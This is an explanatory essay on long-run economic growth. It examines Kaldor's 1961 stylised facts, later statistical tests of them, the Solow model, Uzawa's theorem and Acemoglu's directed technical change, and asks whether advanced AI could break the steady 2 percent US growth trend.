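# Kaldor's growth facts, standard growth models and the possibility of a sudden break in growth

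## Background: the 2 percent trend and the ways it could break

Economic growth is the increase over time in what an economy produces, usually measured by real gross domestic product (GDP) per person. In the United States, real GDP per person has risen by about 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century, doubling roughly every 35 years. Economists designed the standard growth models to reproduce this steady rate. Some economists and many people in the AI industry now think growth could speed up severalfold. Others think it could fade away because birth rates are falling and new discoveries are becoming more expensive.

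GDP is the value that all the producers in a country add in a year, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. Dividing it by the population gives GDP per person. "Real" GDP is adjusted to remove the effect of rising prices. Whatever a country produces is income to somebody, so economists often call GDP per person average income. In the United States, real GDP per person grew 1.9 percent a year between 2021 and 2025, from $63,100 to about $67,900 in 2010 dollars, according to *Constant GDP per capita for the United States* (2026), a World Bank series on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

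### How steady the trend is

In *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Charles Jones combined official US figures, which begin in 1929, with historical estimates for earlier years. US output per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, nearly 17-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where constant percentage growth appears as a straight line, a line rising 2 percent a year runs close to the data for the whole period. The Great Depression cut output per person by nearly 20 percent in four years but had no lasting effect, and by 1939 the economy was passing its previous peak.

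Whether growth has been steady depends on how much variation one tolerates. It averaged 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007, which shortened the doubling time from 40 years to 31. Growth varied more over shorter periods, averaging 2.5 percent between 1950 and 1973 and 1.8 percent between 1973 and 1995. These swings have so far roughly cancelled out. The latest official figures, in FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026), show no visible break yet, with growth of 1.8 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and between 1.6 and 2.3 percent in each of the four quarters before that.

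The United States represents here the "frontier", the group of countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes. A poorer country can grow much faster for a while by adopting methods developed elsewhere, so its growth rate is a poor guide to how fast the leading countries can grow. But a single country can be unrepresentative. Tom Davidson notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, that growth has been less steady in England and in Western Europe as a whole. Before about 1800, growth was far slower everywhere.

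### How economists describe production

A production function is a formula that gives the output an economy can make from any quantities of its inputs. The usual inputs are capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and labour. A common version, the Cobb-Douglas function, is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

where *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labour and α a number between zero and one. Economists often set α at about a third, because owners of capital have historically received about a third of income.

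Doubling both capital and labour in this formula doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. Trammell and Korinek (2020) justify this in their survey of growth models, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, by imagining a second earth with the same people and machines, which would presumably produce as much as the first. If doubling the inputs more than doubled output, returns to scale would be increasing.

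Doubling capital alone raises output by much less, only 26 percent if α is a third. Capital has diminishing returns, so each additional machine adds less than the one before. Davidson's intuition for this is that workers eventually have their hands full with the machines they already have.

The remaining term, *A*, is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured capital and labour do not explain. It includes better technology and anything else the statistics miss, so economists have called it a measure of their ignorance. In a breakdown of US growth since the 1950s, Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, attributes about 1.3 points of the 2 percent to TFP, 0.5 to education and other human capital, 0.2 to a rising share of people in work, and none to growth of capital relative to output.

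Disputes about future growth depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If the relative price of an input falls by 1 percent and buyers respond by using ε percent more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is ε. The elasticity is zero for left and right shoes, because people who have enough left shoes to match their right ones don't want more at any price.

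If an economy's machines multiply a hundredfold while its workforce stays the same, the effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. Assume they start out equally important. With an elasticity of 0.5, output does not quite double, and no number of further machines can take it past double, because the scarcer input limits output when the elasticity is below 1. With an elasticity of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, output rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 2, it rises about thirtyfold and can go on rising without limit. In a later version of their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put today's elasticity between labour and capital at no more than 1, though it may not stay there.

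### Four kinds of change

Everyday talk about growth is imprecise. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Comparing Economies Across Time and Space* explains that "growth fell" in the 1970s means that the growth rate was lower than in the 1960s, though output kept rising. A prediction that some technology will "boost growth" is even vaguer, because it could mean several things with very different consequences.

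A break in the trend could mean a one-off rise in the level of output. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while people were adopting it but not after everyone had one. Suppose an invention makes an economy 10 percent more productive and takes a decade to spread. Growth runs at about 3 percent for those ten years and then returns to 2, while people stay 10 percent richer than they would have been. During that decade, nobody could tell from the growth figures alone whether the move to 3 percent was permanent.

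Growth could instead move permanently to a new constant rate. Trammell and Korinek's example is the Industrial Revolution, which took world growth from near zero to something over 2 percent a year. Because the gain compounds, an economy that shifts from 2 to 3 percent growth is 41 percent richer after 35 years than it would otherwise have been, and the gap keeps widening.

Economists disagree about which technologies can do this. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that two kinds of invention have longer-lasting effects than the light bulb. General purpose technologies, such as electric power, spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Inventions in the method of invention, such as the microscope, make research more efficient. Baily and colleagues see suggestive evidence that generative AI is both.

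The historical record is hard to reconcile with any simple version of this view. In an article quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones lists electrification, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet, some of which also made research more productive, and observes that apparently none of them changed the long-run US growth rate. Jones's 2023 paper offers a possible explanation, which is that growth may have stayed at 2 percent because a new general purpose technology arrived every few decades. On that reading, the trend is partly a series of temporary boosts, each arriving as an earlier one wore off. Steady growth in the past would then not guarantee that the next boost will come, or that it will be the same size.

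Growth could also keep accelerating, so that the percentage rate itself rises over time. Economists call this super-exponential growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, divide it into two types. In a "Type I" explosion the growth rate rises without bound but output is finite at every date: 2 percent this decade, 3 percent the next, 4 percent the one after, and so on for ever. In a "Type II" explosion output becomes infinite at a particular date. Their simplest equation for the second type is

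d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1+φ), with φ greater than zero

where *A* is the level of technology. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate is *A*^φ, so it rises as technology improves. Take φ = 1 and scale the equation so that growth starts at 2 percent. The first doubling of *A* takes 25 years, by which time growth has reached 4 percent. The second takes 12.5 years, the third 6.25, and the whole endless series of doublings adds up to 50 years.

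Trammell and Korinek point out that basic physics rules out both infinite output and eternal growth at a constant rate. They treat such models as describing a path an economy might follow for a time, until land, energy or some other limit starts to constrain growth. The prediction of infinite output is therefore a poor reason either to believe or to dismiss the model's account of the years before it.

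Davidson defines "explosive growth" as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year, roughly ten times today's pace. An economy could cross that threshold either by jumping to a new constant growth rate or by accelerating gradually. Total world output also reflects population growth and catch-up by poorer countries, so the threshold is not directly comparable with the 2 percent trend in output per person.

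Finally, growth could fade towards zero, which economists call stagnation. Income could still keep rising. If US income per person kept rising by about $1,200 a year, as it did on average between 2021 and 2025, its growth rate would fall from 1.8 percent to 1.1 percent after 35 years and continue falling, but income would never stop rising. If growth faded fast enough, income would level off. For example, if growth started at 2 percent and the rate halved every 35 years, income would level off at about 2.7 times what it is today.

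### Rates and levels

The Rule of 70 estimates how many years a growing quantity takes to double by dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate. It works well at low rates but less well at high ones. At 30 percent, it gives 2.3 years, while the exact answer is 2.6.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
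| 5% | 14 years | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Most people have poor intuitions about the first column and better ones about the last two. Ben Moll and Alex Imas start from this observation in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), which argues that double-digit growth is unlikely soon. They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time sounds like a lot, and it takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as they were at the start.

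A slow start raises the growth rate needed later. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires 6.1 percent a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires almost 25 percent.

Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Sustained for 15 years, that would make the economy between four and eight times its present size. This multiple shows how large the claim is, but not that it is false, because an eightfold rise seems absurd to us as a result of living in an economy that has grown at 2 percent.

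### What the trend and the models might exclude

If economists build a model to produce steady growth, the fact that it does so adds little evidence that growth will stay steady. Jones writes in his 2015 survey that all modern theories of growth "are designed with this fact in mind", referring to steady growth. Aghion and his co-authors likewise describe standard theory as concerned with matching the regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor set out in 1961, which include constant growth.

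The question is whether the facts and models that economists trust rule out a break in the trend or just leave out the possibility. A model would rule it out if growth returned to a constant rate under any plausible change in how people produce things. If the modeller simply assumed the constant rate, the model doesn't test whether a break could happen. Davidson found that most of the papers he examined that project output to 2100 make this kind of assumption, with technology improving at a constant percentage rate.

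People who disagree sharply about future growth agree that it could accelerate, at least in principle. Davidson considers both explosive growth and stagnation plausible this century. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls an acceleration "distinctly possible" but expects it to be slow to arrive. Moll and Imas, who have bet money against annual US growth per person reaching 15 percent by 2033, write that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth rates in single digits. They disagree about which assumptions will hold in practice, and for how long.

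## What Kaldor claimed and whether it still holds

The regularities that growth models must match come from Kaldor's *Capital Accumulation and Economic Growth* (1961), the written version of a talk that the Cambridge economist gave at a conference on capital theory. Kaldor argued that any model should explain the economic process as we actually find it, and he offered six "stylized facts" as a place to start. Smith (2019), in *The Great Ratios in economics*, quotes them nearly in full. In paraphrase, they are:

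1. Total output and output per worker grow at a steady trend rate, and nobody has recorded a tendency for productivity growth to fall.
2. Capital per worker keeps rising, however one measures capital.
3. The rate of profit on capital is steady, at least in developed capitalist societies, and well above the yield on safe government bonds.
4. The ratio of capital to output is steady over long periods, after allowing for how fully firms use their capacity.
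5. Profits take a larger share of income where investment takes a larger share of output. Where the investment share is constant, profits and wages also keep constant shares.
6. Growth rates differ a good deal between societies, with the fast-growing ones ranging from about 2 to 5 percent a year.

Economists usually call only the first five the Kaldor facts. They also tend to drop the correlation in the fifth, reducing it to the claim that labour and capital receive constant shares of income.

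Kaldor did not vouch for the accuracy of these facts. He thought statisticians' figures came with too many snags and qualifications for anyone to summarise them accurately, so the theorist should be free to "concentrate on broad tendencies, ignoring individual detail", and to look for a hypothesis that explains those tendencies "without necessarily committing himself on the historical accuracy" of the summary.

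He also gave very little evidence. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, point out that the paper usually cited for the facts presents no evidence for them. Kaldor reported patterns that he had distilled from other people's work. According to Arroyo Abad and Khalifa's *What are stylized facts?*, he mentioned only two countries, the United States and Britain, and cited a single source for the history of British profit rates. Economists at the Corfu conference disagreed about whether the American capital-output ratio was stable, even though they were looking at the same figures.

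### How the facts depend on one another

The five facts contain fewer than five separate claims. Capital's share of income equals the return on capital multiplied by the capital-output ratio:

*rK*/*Y* = *r* × (*K*/*Y*)

where *r* is the return, *K* capital and *Y* output. In Herrendorf and colleagues' postwar US data, the return averages 11.1 percent and the capital stock is worth 2.89 years of output. Multiplying them gives 32 percent, which is capital's share, and labour gets the other 68 percent. If two of these three quantities are constant, the third has to be constant as well.

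A constant capital-output ratio also means that capital grows as fast as output, so if output per worker grows steadily, capital per worker must too. If workers' share of income is constant, real wages must grow as fast as productivity, as Kaldor noted.

There are three independent claims: output per worker grows steadily, and two of the ratios are constant. Only the first concerns the speed of growth. An economy in which output, capital and wages all grew by 10 percent a year could keep the same constant ratios as one growing by 2 percent. Kaldor's sixth statement makes a similar point, that income shares and the capital-output ratio are constant in countries growing at different rates. Evidence that the ratios are stable is therefore little help in judging whether the growth rate can change.

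### An argument against neoclassical theory

Kaldor meant his list as a challenge to neoclassical theory, in which each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. Capital has diminishing returns, so a neoclassical economist in 1961 could be expected to predict that profit rates would fall as businesses accumulated more machines per worker. Kaldor noted that Adam Smith, Ricardo and Marx had also predicted a falling rate of profit, for other reasons. If capital per worker kept rising while the rate of profit stayed constant, something was wrong with neoclassical theory. Kaldor concluded that the theory could not plausibly explain any of the six facts, and he proposed his own model.

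Neoclassical economists reconciled their model with Kaldor's facts by assuming that technical progress acts as if it multiplied the number of workers. Such progress can raise the return on capital as fast as accumulation lowers it. In *The New Kaldor Facts*, Jones and Romer (2010) wrote that the first five facts had "moved from research papers to textbooks" and described the neoclassical growth model as one of the great successes of growth theory. They saw no remaining debate about what a model needs in order to explain the facts. Smith finds it ironic that economists now regard the facts as part of the model Kaldor thought they refuted.

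I doubt that this would have satisfied Kaldor, given how his paper begins.

He complains there about economists who leave technical progress out of a model and then blame technical progress when the model doesn't fit the historical record. The neoclassical model includes technical progress but takes its pace as given, and that pace determines the growth rate.

### The first statistical test

Klein and Kosobud (1961), in *Some Econometrics of Growth*, tested a list similar to Kaldor's in the same year. Their "great ratios" included the capital-output ratio, labour's share of income, the savings rate and capital per worker. Using US data for 1900 to 1953, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each ratio to test whether it rose or fell at a constant percentage rate. Smith reports that they found significant trends in every ratio except labour's share and the proportion of people in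 the labour force.

As Kaldor expected, Klein and Kosobud found a trend in capital per worker and none in the wage share. But they also found a trend in the capital-output ratio, which he had said was steady. If the ratio had a trend while income shares did not, the return on capital must have been moving in the opposite direction, which counts against his third fact too.

The test was weak by modern standards. Each year's ratio is close to the previous year's, so 54 annual figures contain much less information than 54 independent ones, and the usual formulas make a trend look more certain than it is. Smith adds that a period that included two world wars may have been too short and too disturbed to reveal long-run behaviour. Theorists adopted Kaldor's version anyway and used the constant income shares to justify the Cobb-Douglas production function. Robert Solow, who built the best-known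 neoclassical growth model, agreed that the facts were stylised but thought it "possible to question whether they are facts".

### The United States and Britain since the war

Herrendorf and colleagues re-examined Kaldor's two countries using postwar data. They chose these countries partly because neither went through a long recovery from wartime destruction or a large change of institutions. They excluded France, Germany, Italy and Japan, which spent decades catching up. That makes sense for studying growth at the frontier, but it leaves out the rich countries where growth was least steady.

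They concluded that constant trends are still a reasonable first description of most of the data. Their averages for growth per worker, in percent a year, show how much that description leaves out:

| | 1947–2017 | 1947–67 | 1967–87 | 1987–2007 | 2007–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| UK output | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| US capital | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

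US output per worker would double in 26 years at its 1947–67 growth rate, but would take 63 years at its 2007–17 rate. The Great Recession lowered the average for 2007–17, but growth had already slowed well before then. The second half of Kaldor's first fact, that nobody had recorded a fall in productivity growth, is no longer true of either country.

The trend in the capital-output ratio depends on how one measures it. US capital per worker grew about 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly than output per worker, which over 70 years would reduce the quantity of capital relative to output by roughly a quarter. Yet Herrendorf and colleagues find no trend in the US ratio, because they measure both capital and output in current dollars. The two results are compatible if capital goods became more expensive relative to other things. They prefer current values because ratios of inflation-adjusted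 quantities depend on the choice of base year or have no clear meaning. In Britain, however, the current-value ratio has risen, mainly because houses have become so expensive.

Whether an economy passes Kaldor's first test, steady growth, can also depend on the prices used to add up its output. Herrendorf and colleagues describe a model economy in which productivity grows at a constant rate in making investment goods, such as machines, but ever more slowly in making consumer goods and services. Growth is constant if one values its total output in machines, but slows down if one measures output the way national statisticians measure GDP.

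Economists also disagree about the return on capital. Herrendorf and colleagues find no trend in the United States or Britain. Arroyo Abad and Khalifa consider Kaldor's claim of a constant return largely discredited. They cite a textbook in which Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin report that the claim holds only for Britain and that returns fall in most other economies as they develop. The choice of countries may explain much of the disagreement, since a country short of capital can expect high returns at first and lower ones later.

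Whether this fact holds also depends on how it is defined. Jones and Romer restate it as a stable "real interest rate, or return on capital", though Kaldor had distinguished profits from bond yields. Interest rates have not been stable. Smith describes a study by Del Negro and colleagues, which found that the world real interest rate stayed around 2 to 2.5 percent from 1870 until about 1980 and then declined.

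### Seventeen countries since 1870

A single country's history may be too short to show whether a ratio returns to its old level after a war or a depression. *Revisiting the Great Ratios Hypothesis* (Chudik, Pesaran and Smith, 2023) therefore pools data from up to 17 countries between 1870 and 2016. For each pair of variables, it estimates how much one rises in the long run when the other rises by 1 percent. If their ratio is stable, both rise by 1 percent. The method allows for periods when the normal adjustment fails and for shocks that hit several countries at once.

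They examined seven pairs, two of which concern balanced growth. When GDP per person rises by 1 percent, consumption per person rises by 0.907 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.884 to 0.930). When GDP rises by 1 percent, investment rises by 1.044 percent (interval 1.029 to 1.059). Although both intervals exclude 1, the researchers count both results as support for balanced growth, because the estimates are close to 1 and such a large dataset can detect very small differences.

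Small departures from a coefficient of 1 add up over a century and a half, however. With a coefficient of 0.907, the 17-fold rise in US output per person since 1870 would go with a 13-fold rise in consumption, so consumption would fall by about 23 percent relative to output. With a coefficient of 1.044, investment would rise by about 13 percent relative to output. A theorist could reasonably ignore such slow drifts over a decade or two, but they mean that the ratios are not constant.

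The other five pairs concern foreign trade, public debt, interest rates, inflation and money growth. The results range from very close to 1, for short-term and long-term interest rates, to clear failure for the two pairs that involve inflation. Chudik, Pesaran and Smith call the interpretation a matter of judgement in their summary for general readers, *‘Great ratios’ in economics don’t all add up*. A believer could point out that five of the seven estimates lie in a narrow range around 1, while a nonbeliever could reply that only two are statistically indistinguishable from 1. The study did not test two of Kaldor's own constants, the capital-output ratio and the labour share.

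Attfield and Temple, cited by Smith, found more support for stable consumption and investment ratios in the United States and Britain after they allowed the normal level of each ratio to shift. Such shifts make sense in theory, because the level at which a ratio settles depends on things that can change, such as how much people save. But this kind of evidence suggests stable periods separated by occasional shifts, and it doesn't rule out another shift.

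### The fall in labour's share

Labour's share of income is the constant that has most clearly failed in the United States. Herrendorf and colleagues find that it swung widely without a trend before 1990 and has declined since. In the nonfarm business sector, labour's share of output fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports 52.7 percent for the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

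Other measures give different levels. Workers' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Herrendorf and colleagues find a postwar average of 68 percent for corporations alone.

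Much of the disagreement comes from deciding which income to count as pay. A self-employed plumber's earnings are partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools, and nobody records the split. Suppose employees receive 50 of every 100 dollars of income, the self-employed receive 10, and the remaining 40 go to profits and rents. Labour's share is 50 percent if self-employed income counts as profit, 60 percent if it counts as pay, and 56 percent (50 out of 90) if it is left out. Using only corporate data avoids the problem but leaves out the rest of the economy. Smith adds that the treatment of chief executives' salaries, which some would regard as a share of profits, also makes a large difference.

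The measured labour share also depends on the denominator. Gross domestic income covers the whole economy, including rents on housing, which involve little labour. Levels of 49.6 percent on one measure and 52.7 percent on another are therefore consistent, and subtracting either from the 68 percent corporate average would not show how far the share has fallen. All three measures have fallen, however.

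A long decline can still reverse. Herrendorf and colleagues found that Britain's labour share fell in the 1970s and 1980s and then returned to its average of about two-thirds. Smith shows that a British series going back to 1760 has several lasting shifts in level, and says that whether to call it stable is a matter of judgement. A share cannot fall for ever, because it cannot go below zero.

The decline in labour's share of income is hard to reconcile with the other facts. If that share falls by five percentage points, capital's share rises by five, so either the return on capital or the capital-output ratio has to rise. With the ratio fixed at 2.89, the return would rise from 11.1 to 12.8 percent. Herrendorf and colleagues find a trend in the US labour share but not in the return or the ratio, and these findings cannot all be exactly right. Probably the return, the ratio or both have changed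 by an amount that is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Growth in output per person shows no comparable break, so one of Kaldor's constants can drift for decades without the growth rate changing as well.

### The new Kaldor facts

When Jones and Romer updated Kaldor's list in 2010, they treated the first five facts as settled. Herrendorf and colleagues date the slowdown in productivity growth to more than thirty years before that, and the start of the fall in the US labour share to about twenty years before. Jones and Romer focused on what the old list left out, and wanted growth theory to explain ideas, institutions, population and human capital (people's education and skills) as well as machines.

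Two of their six new facts are about differences between countries. Growth rates vary more among countries far from the technological frontier than among those close to it, and measured inputs explain less than half of the large gaps in income. Two more are about skills. Human capital per worker is rising sharply throughout the world, yet skilled workers' wages have not fallen for any sustained period relative to those of unskilled workers. Another is that markets keep getting larger. World trade nearly doubled as a share of world GDP between 1960 and the late 2000s, and foreign direct investment rose from less than 0.1 percent of world GDP in 1965 to 2.8 percent in 2006.

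Jones and Romer's remaining fact is that growth in both population and income per person has accelerated over thousands of years, from almost nothing to the rates of the last century. This is compatible with Kaldor's first fact, because his list describes about a century in a few rich countries. Economics thus teaches both steady and accelerating growth as basic regularities, and which one a forecaster sees depends on how far back they look.

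Jones and Romer argue that growth accelerated because many people can use the same idea at once. Every carpenter in the world can use the fact that a triangle with sides of three, four and five has a right angle, while only one at a time can use a particular tape measure. An idea is therefore worth more when more people can use it, and a larger population also discovers more ideas. This reasoning does not imply that growth should settle at 2 percent in particular.

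### What a stylised fact allows a forecaster to infer

Arroyo Abad and Khalifa, an economist and a philosopher, define a stylised fact as a statement about a real pattern that theory ought to explain, but that economists know they cannot infer from reliable data. They consider this status temporary, because as data improve, economists either confirm the statement, often for a narrower set of cases, or give it up. They think most of Kaldor's facts have been confirmed for developed countries. They also argue that Kaldor's facts were useful in 1961 because economists on both sides found them plausible, so neither side could dismiss them as the other's invention. This was a good reason to build theories around the facts, but it was not evidence that the patterns would last.

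A forecaster who treated steady growth as a law could rule out 10 percent growth, or stagnation, without examining the proposed cause. But a law would have to hold in new conditions, and some mechanism would have to pull growth back whenever it deviated. Chudik and colleagues found partial support for that kind of pull between pairs of variables, but none of the tests described here shows one for the growth rate. Growth per worker in the United States slowed after the 1960s and had not regained its earlier pace by 2017. The long acceleration before the twentieth century would also be a large exception to the law.

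The record supports a more modest use of Kaldor's facts, as a summary of how rich economies behaved over a particular period. Used this way, they provide a starting estimate for a future that resembles the past. Forecasters should consider the variation as well as the average, because average US growth per worker varied considerably across the three 20-year periods since 1947, from 1.4 to 2.7 percent. Three periods are also very few for judging how often breaks occur. Herrendorf and colleagues note that a lasting shift from one steady growth rate to another is hard to detect and usually becomes clear only long afterwards.

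Economists mostly use the Kaldor facts to decide which models to take seriously. Herrendorf and colleagues call consistency with them the "minimum requirement" for a credible growth model. This requirement is sensible when applied to the past. A forecaster can use it to reject a model that implies wild swings in US growth since 1900, but not a model that fits the twentieth century and then departs from the Kaldor facts because, for example, machines become able to do work that only people could do before.

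Modellers often go further and require growth to settle at a constant rate forever. Herrendorf and colleagues study such paths because they match the Kaldor facts and because they determine how the model behaves in the distant future, which makes it easier to solve. The second reason is a matter of convenience. Smith says it is sometimes unclear whether economists treat the constant ratios as facts to match or as conditions that steady growth requires. If they are conditions, the historical record adds no support to a model's forecast of steady growth in 2060.

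## How standard models produce steady growth

Robert Solow and Trevor Swan independently published the basic neoclassical growth model in 1956, five years before Kaldor's list appeared. In the model, people invest part of what they produce in new capital. Because capital has diminishing returns, the economy settles on a balanced growth path, along which every variable grows at a constant rate. This explains why output, capital and wages might grow in step. Solow took the pace of technical progress as given, so the model does not explain why output per worker grows by 2 percent a year rather than 0 or 10.

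### The Solow model step by step

A convenient version of the model uses the Cobb-Douglas production function, with technology multiplying the number of workers:

*Y* = *K*^α × (*AL*)^(1−α)

Here *A* measures how many workers' worth of labour each worker supplies, rather than total factor productivity. If *A* doubles, one worker with the same machines produces what two produced before. Economists call this kind of technical progress labour-augmenting and call *AL* effective labour.

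The workforce *L* grows at a rate *n* and technology *A* at a rate *g*. People invest a fraction *s* of output, and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year. The capital stock therefore changes by

d*K*/d*t* = *sY* − δ*K*

Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate of capital, *s*(*Y*/*K*) − δ. Capital grows more slowly when there is more of it relative to output, because investment is proportional to output while wear and tear is proportional to the capital stock.

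Output grows at a weighted average of the growth rates of its two inputs, with weight α on capital and 1 − α on effective labour, which grows at *n* + *g*. If capital is growing faster than *n* + *g*, it is also growing faster than output. The capital-output ratio then rises, which slows the growth of capital. If capital is growing more slowly than *n* + *g*, the ratio falls and the growth of capital picks up. The ratio stops moving only when capital grows at exactly *n* + *g*:

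*s*(*Y*/*K*) − δ = *n* + *g*, so *K*/*Y* = *s*/(*n* + *g* + δ)

From then on output also grows at *n* + *g*, and output per worker grows at *g*.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and invests 24 percent of it. Capital wears out at 5 percent a year, the workforce grows by 1 percent and technology by 2 percent. The capital-output ratio is then 24/(1 + 2 + 5) = 3, so the capital stock is worth 300. Of the 24 invested, 15 replaces worn-out capital and the other 9 increases the stock by 3 percent. Output also grows by 3 percent, so the ratio stays constant. If owners of capital receive a third of income, they earn 33.3 a year on capital worth 300, a gross return of 11.1 percent, or 6.1 percent after allowing for wear.

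An economy that starts with capital of 200 still invests 24 but loses just 10 to wear, so its capital grows by 7 percent and its output per worker by 3.3 percent. If it starts with capital of 400, output per worker grows by only 1.3 percent. In both cases, half the gap between the capital-output ratio and its long-run value of 3 closes in about 13 years.

If people raise their saving rate from 24 to 32 percent, growth in output per worker jumps to 2.9 percent and then drifts back to 2. The capital-output ratio settles at 4, and people end up 15 percent richer than they would have been, which is a one-off change in level. If technology starts growing by 10 percent a year, output per worker eventually grows by 10 percent too, with a capital-output ratio of 1.5 and a gross return on capital of 22 percent. If technology stops improving, growth in output per worker fades to zero. All three economies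 end up on balanced growth paths because capital adjusts to technology, but the model has no mechanism that moves technology growth towards 2 percent.

### Checking the result against Kaldor's facts

The postwar US averages that Herrendorf and colleagues calculated are close to the worked example, partly because economists choose inputs like these to fit such figures:

| | Worked example | US postwar average |
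|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per worker | 2% | 1.8% |
| Growth of capital per worker | 2% | 1.4% |
| Gross return on capital | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Capital-output ratio | 3 | 2.89 |
| Capital's share of income | 33% | 32% |

In the model, all five lines stay constant forever once the economy is on its balanced path. Wages also grow by 2 percent a year.

The model doesn't reproduce all of Kaldor's facts. Kaldor linked high investment to a high share of profits, but with a Cobb-Douglas function, capital's share is α however much people invest. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, more investment lowers capital's share, the opposite of what Kaldor described. The simple model also has no risk, so it can't explain why the rate of profit exceeds the yield on safe bonds. And in the model, countries' long-run growth rates can differ only if their technology improves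 at different rates.

Herrendorf and colleagues concede that constant growth in population and technology is a stringent condition that real economies are unlikely to meet, but they argue that it only has to hold on average. If both growth rates fluctuate around unchanging trends, the economy will fluctuate around its balanced path. This is a fair defence of the model as a description of the past, but a forecaster needs to know whether those trends will stay unchanged.

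### Uzawa's theorem

Solow could have let technology multiply machines instead of workers. In 1961 the Japanese economist Hirofumi Uzawa showed that this choice matters a great deal. Jones and Scrimgeour (2004), in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*, noticed that the literature lacked a clear statement of the result and supplied one. Suppose a neoclassical economy is on a path where output per worker grows at a constant positive rate *g*, and capital and labour each receive a constant share of income above zero. Then it must be possible, along that path, to write production as

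*Y* = *G*(*K*, *AL*)

where *A* grows at the rate *g* and *G* is an unchanging function with constant returns to scale. In other words, one must be able to express all technical progress as labour-augmenting.

*A Variant of Uzawa's Theorem* (Schlicht, 2006) gives the shortest proof, which needs no assumption about income shares. It assumes that output, consumption and capital each grow at a constant rate. Investment has to replace worn-out capital and add to the stock, so it grows at the same rate as capital. Output is consumption plus investment, and the sum of two quantities growing at different constant rates does not grow at a constant rate. So output and capital must grow at the same rate.

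The rest of the proof follows from constant returns to scale. Suppose output and capital have both risen eightfold while the workforce has doubled. With the original technology, eight times the capital and eight times the workers would have produced eight times the output. The economy has produced that output with only twice the workers, so technical progress has had the same effect as turning each worker into four. The same reasoning applies at every date on the path.

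The theorem does not restrict what inventions look like. With a Cobb-Douglas function and α equal to a third, making every machine twice as productive has the same effect on output as making every worker 41 percent more productive. An economist could describe the progress either way, and growth could still be balanced.

With any other elasticity of substitution, the two kinds of progress differ. If the elasticity is 0.5 and capital receives a third of income, doubling the productivity of every machine cuts capital's share to a fifth, with the numbers of machines and workers unchanged. Further doublings would push it towards zero. Jones and Scrimgeour's intuition is that unless progress is labour-augmenting, the return on capital must drift up or down.

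Schlicht concludes that steady growth is "a highly singular and therefore highly improbable case". He recalls that he and many other theorists gave up on growth theory around 1970 because they did not want to build on such shaky foundations. But steady growth is improbable only if nothing steers inventors towards labour-augmenting progress.

### Why firms might augment labour

The economist Daron Acemoglu proposed such a force in *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change* (2003). In his model, firms can invent new products that use either labour or capital. Each existing labour-using product employs an equal share of the workforce and earns a fixed markup on its wage bill. The profit from inventing one more is therefore proportional to total wages divided by the number of such products.

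Acemoglu also assumes that research builds on earlier inventions, so the same effort yields twice as many new products when twice as many already exist. The number of products then cancels out of the reward for research. The reward for labour-using research is proportional to total labour income, and the reward for capital-using research is proportional to total capital income.

Inventors therefore respond to the division of income. If capital's share is unusually large, they develop capital-using products. When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, this makes the services of capital so much cheaper that capital's share falls, which removes the incentive. An unusually large labour share has the opposite effect. Saving keeps adding to the stock of capital but cannot add workers in the same way, so the shares stay in balance only if inventors raise the effective supply of labour. In the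 long run, all net technical progress therefore augments labour.

The balance is stable only if the elasticity of substitution is below 1. Acemoglu cites surveys in which most estimates lie between 0.3 and 0.7. In the working-paper version, *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2000), the economy never settles on a balanced path if the elasticity is above 1. The elasticity could be that high if machines became able to replace workers easily.

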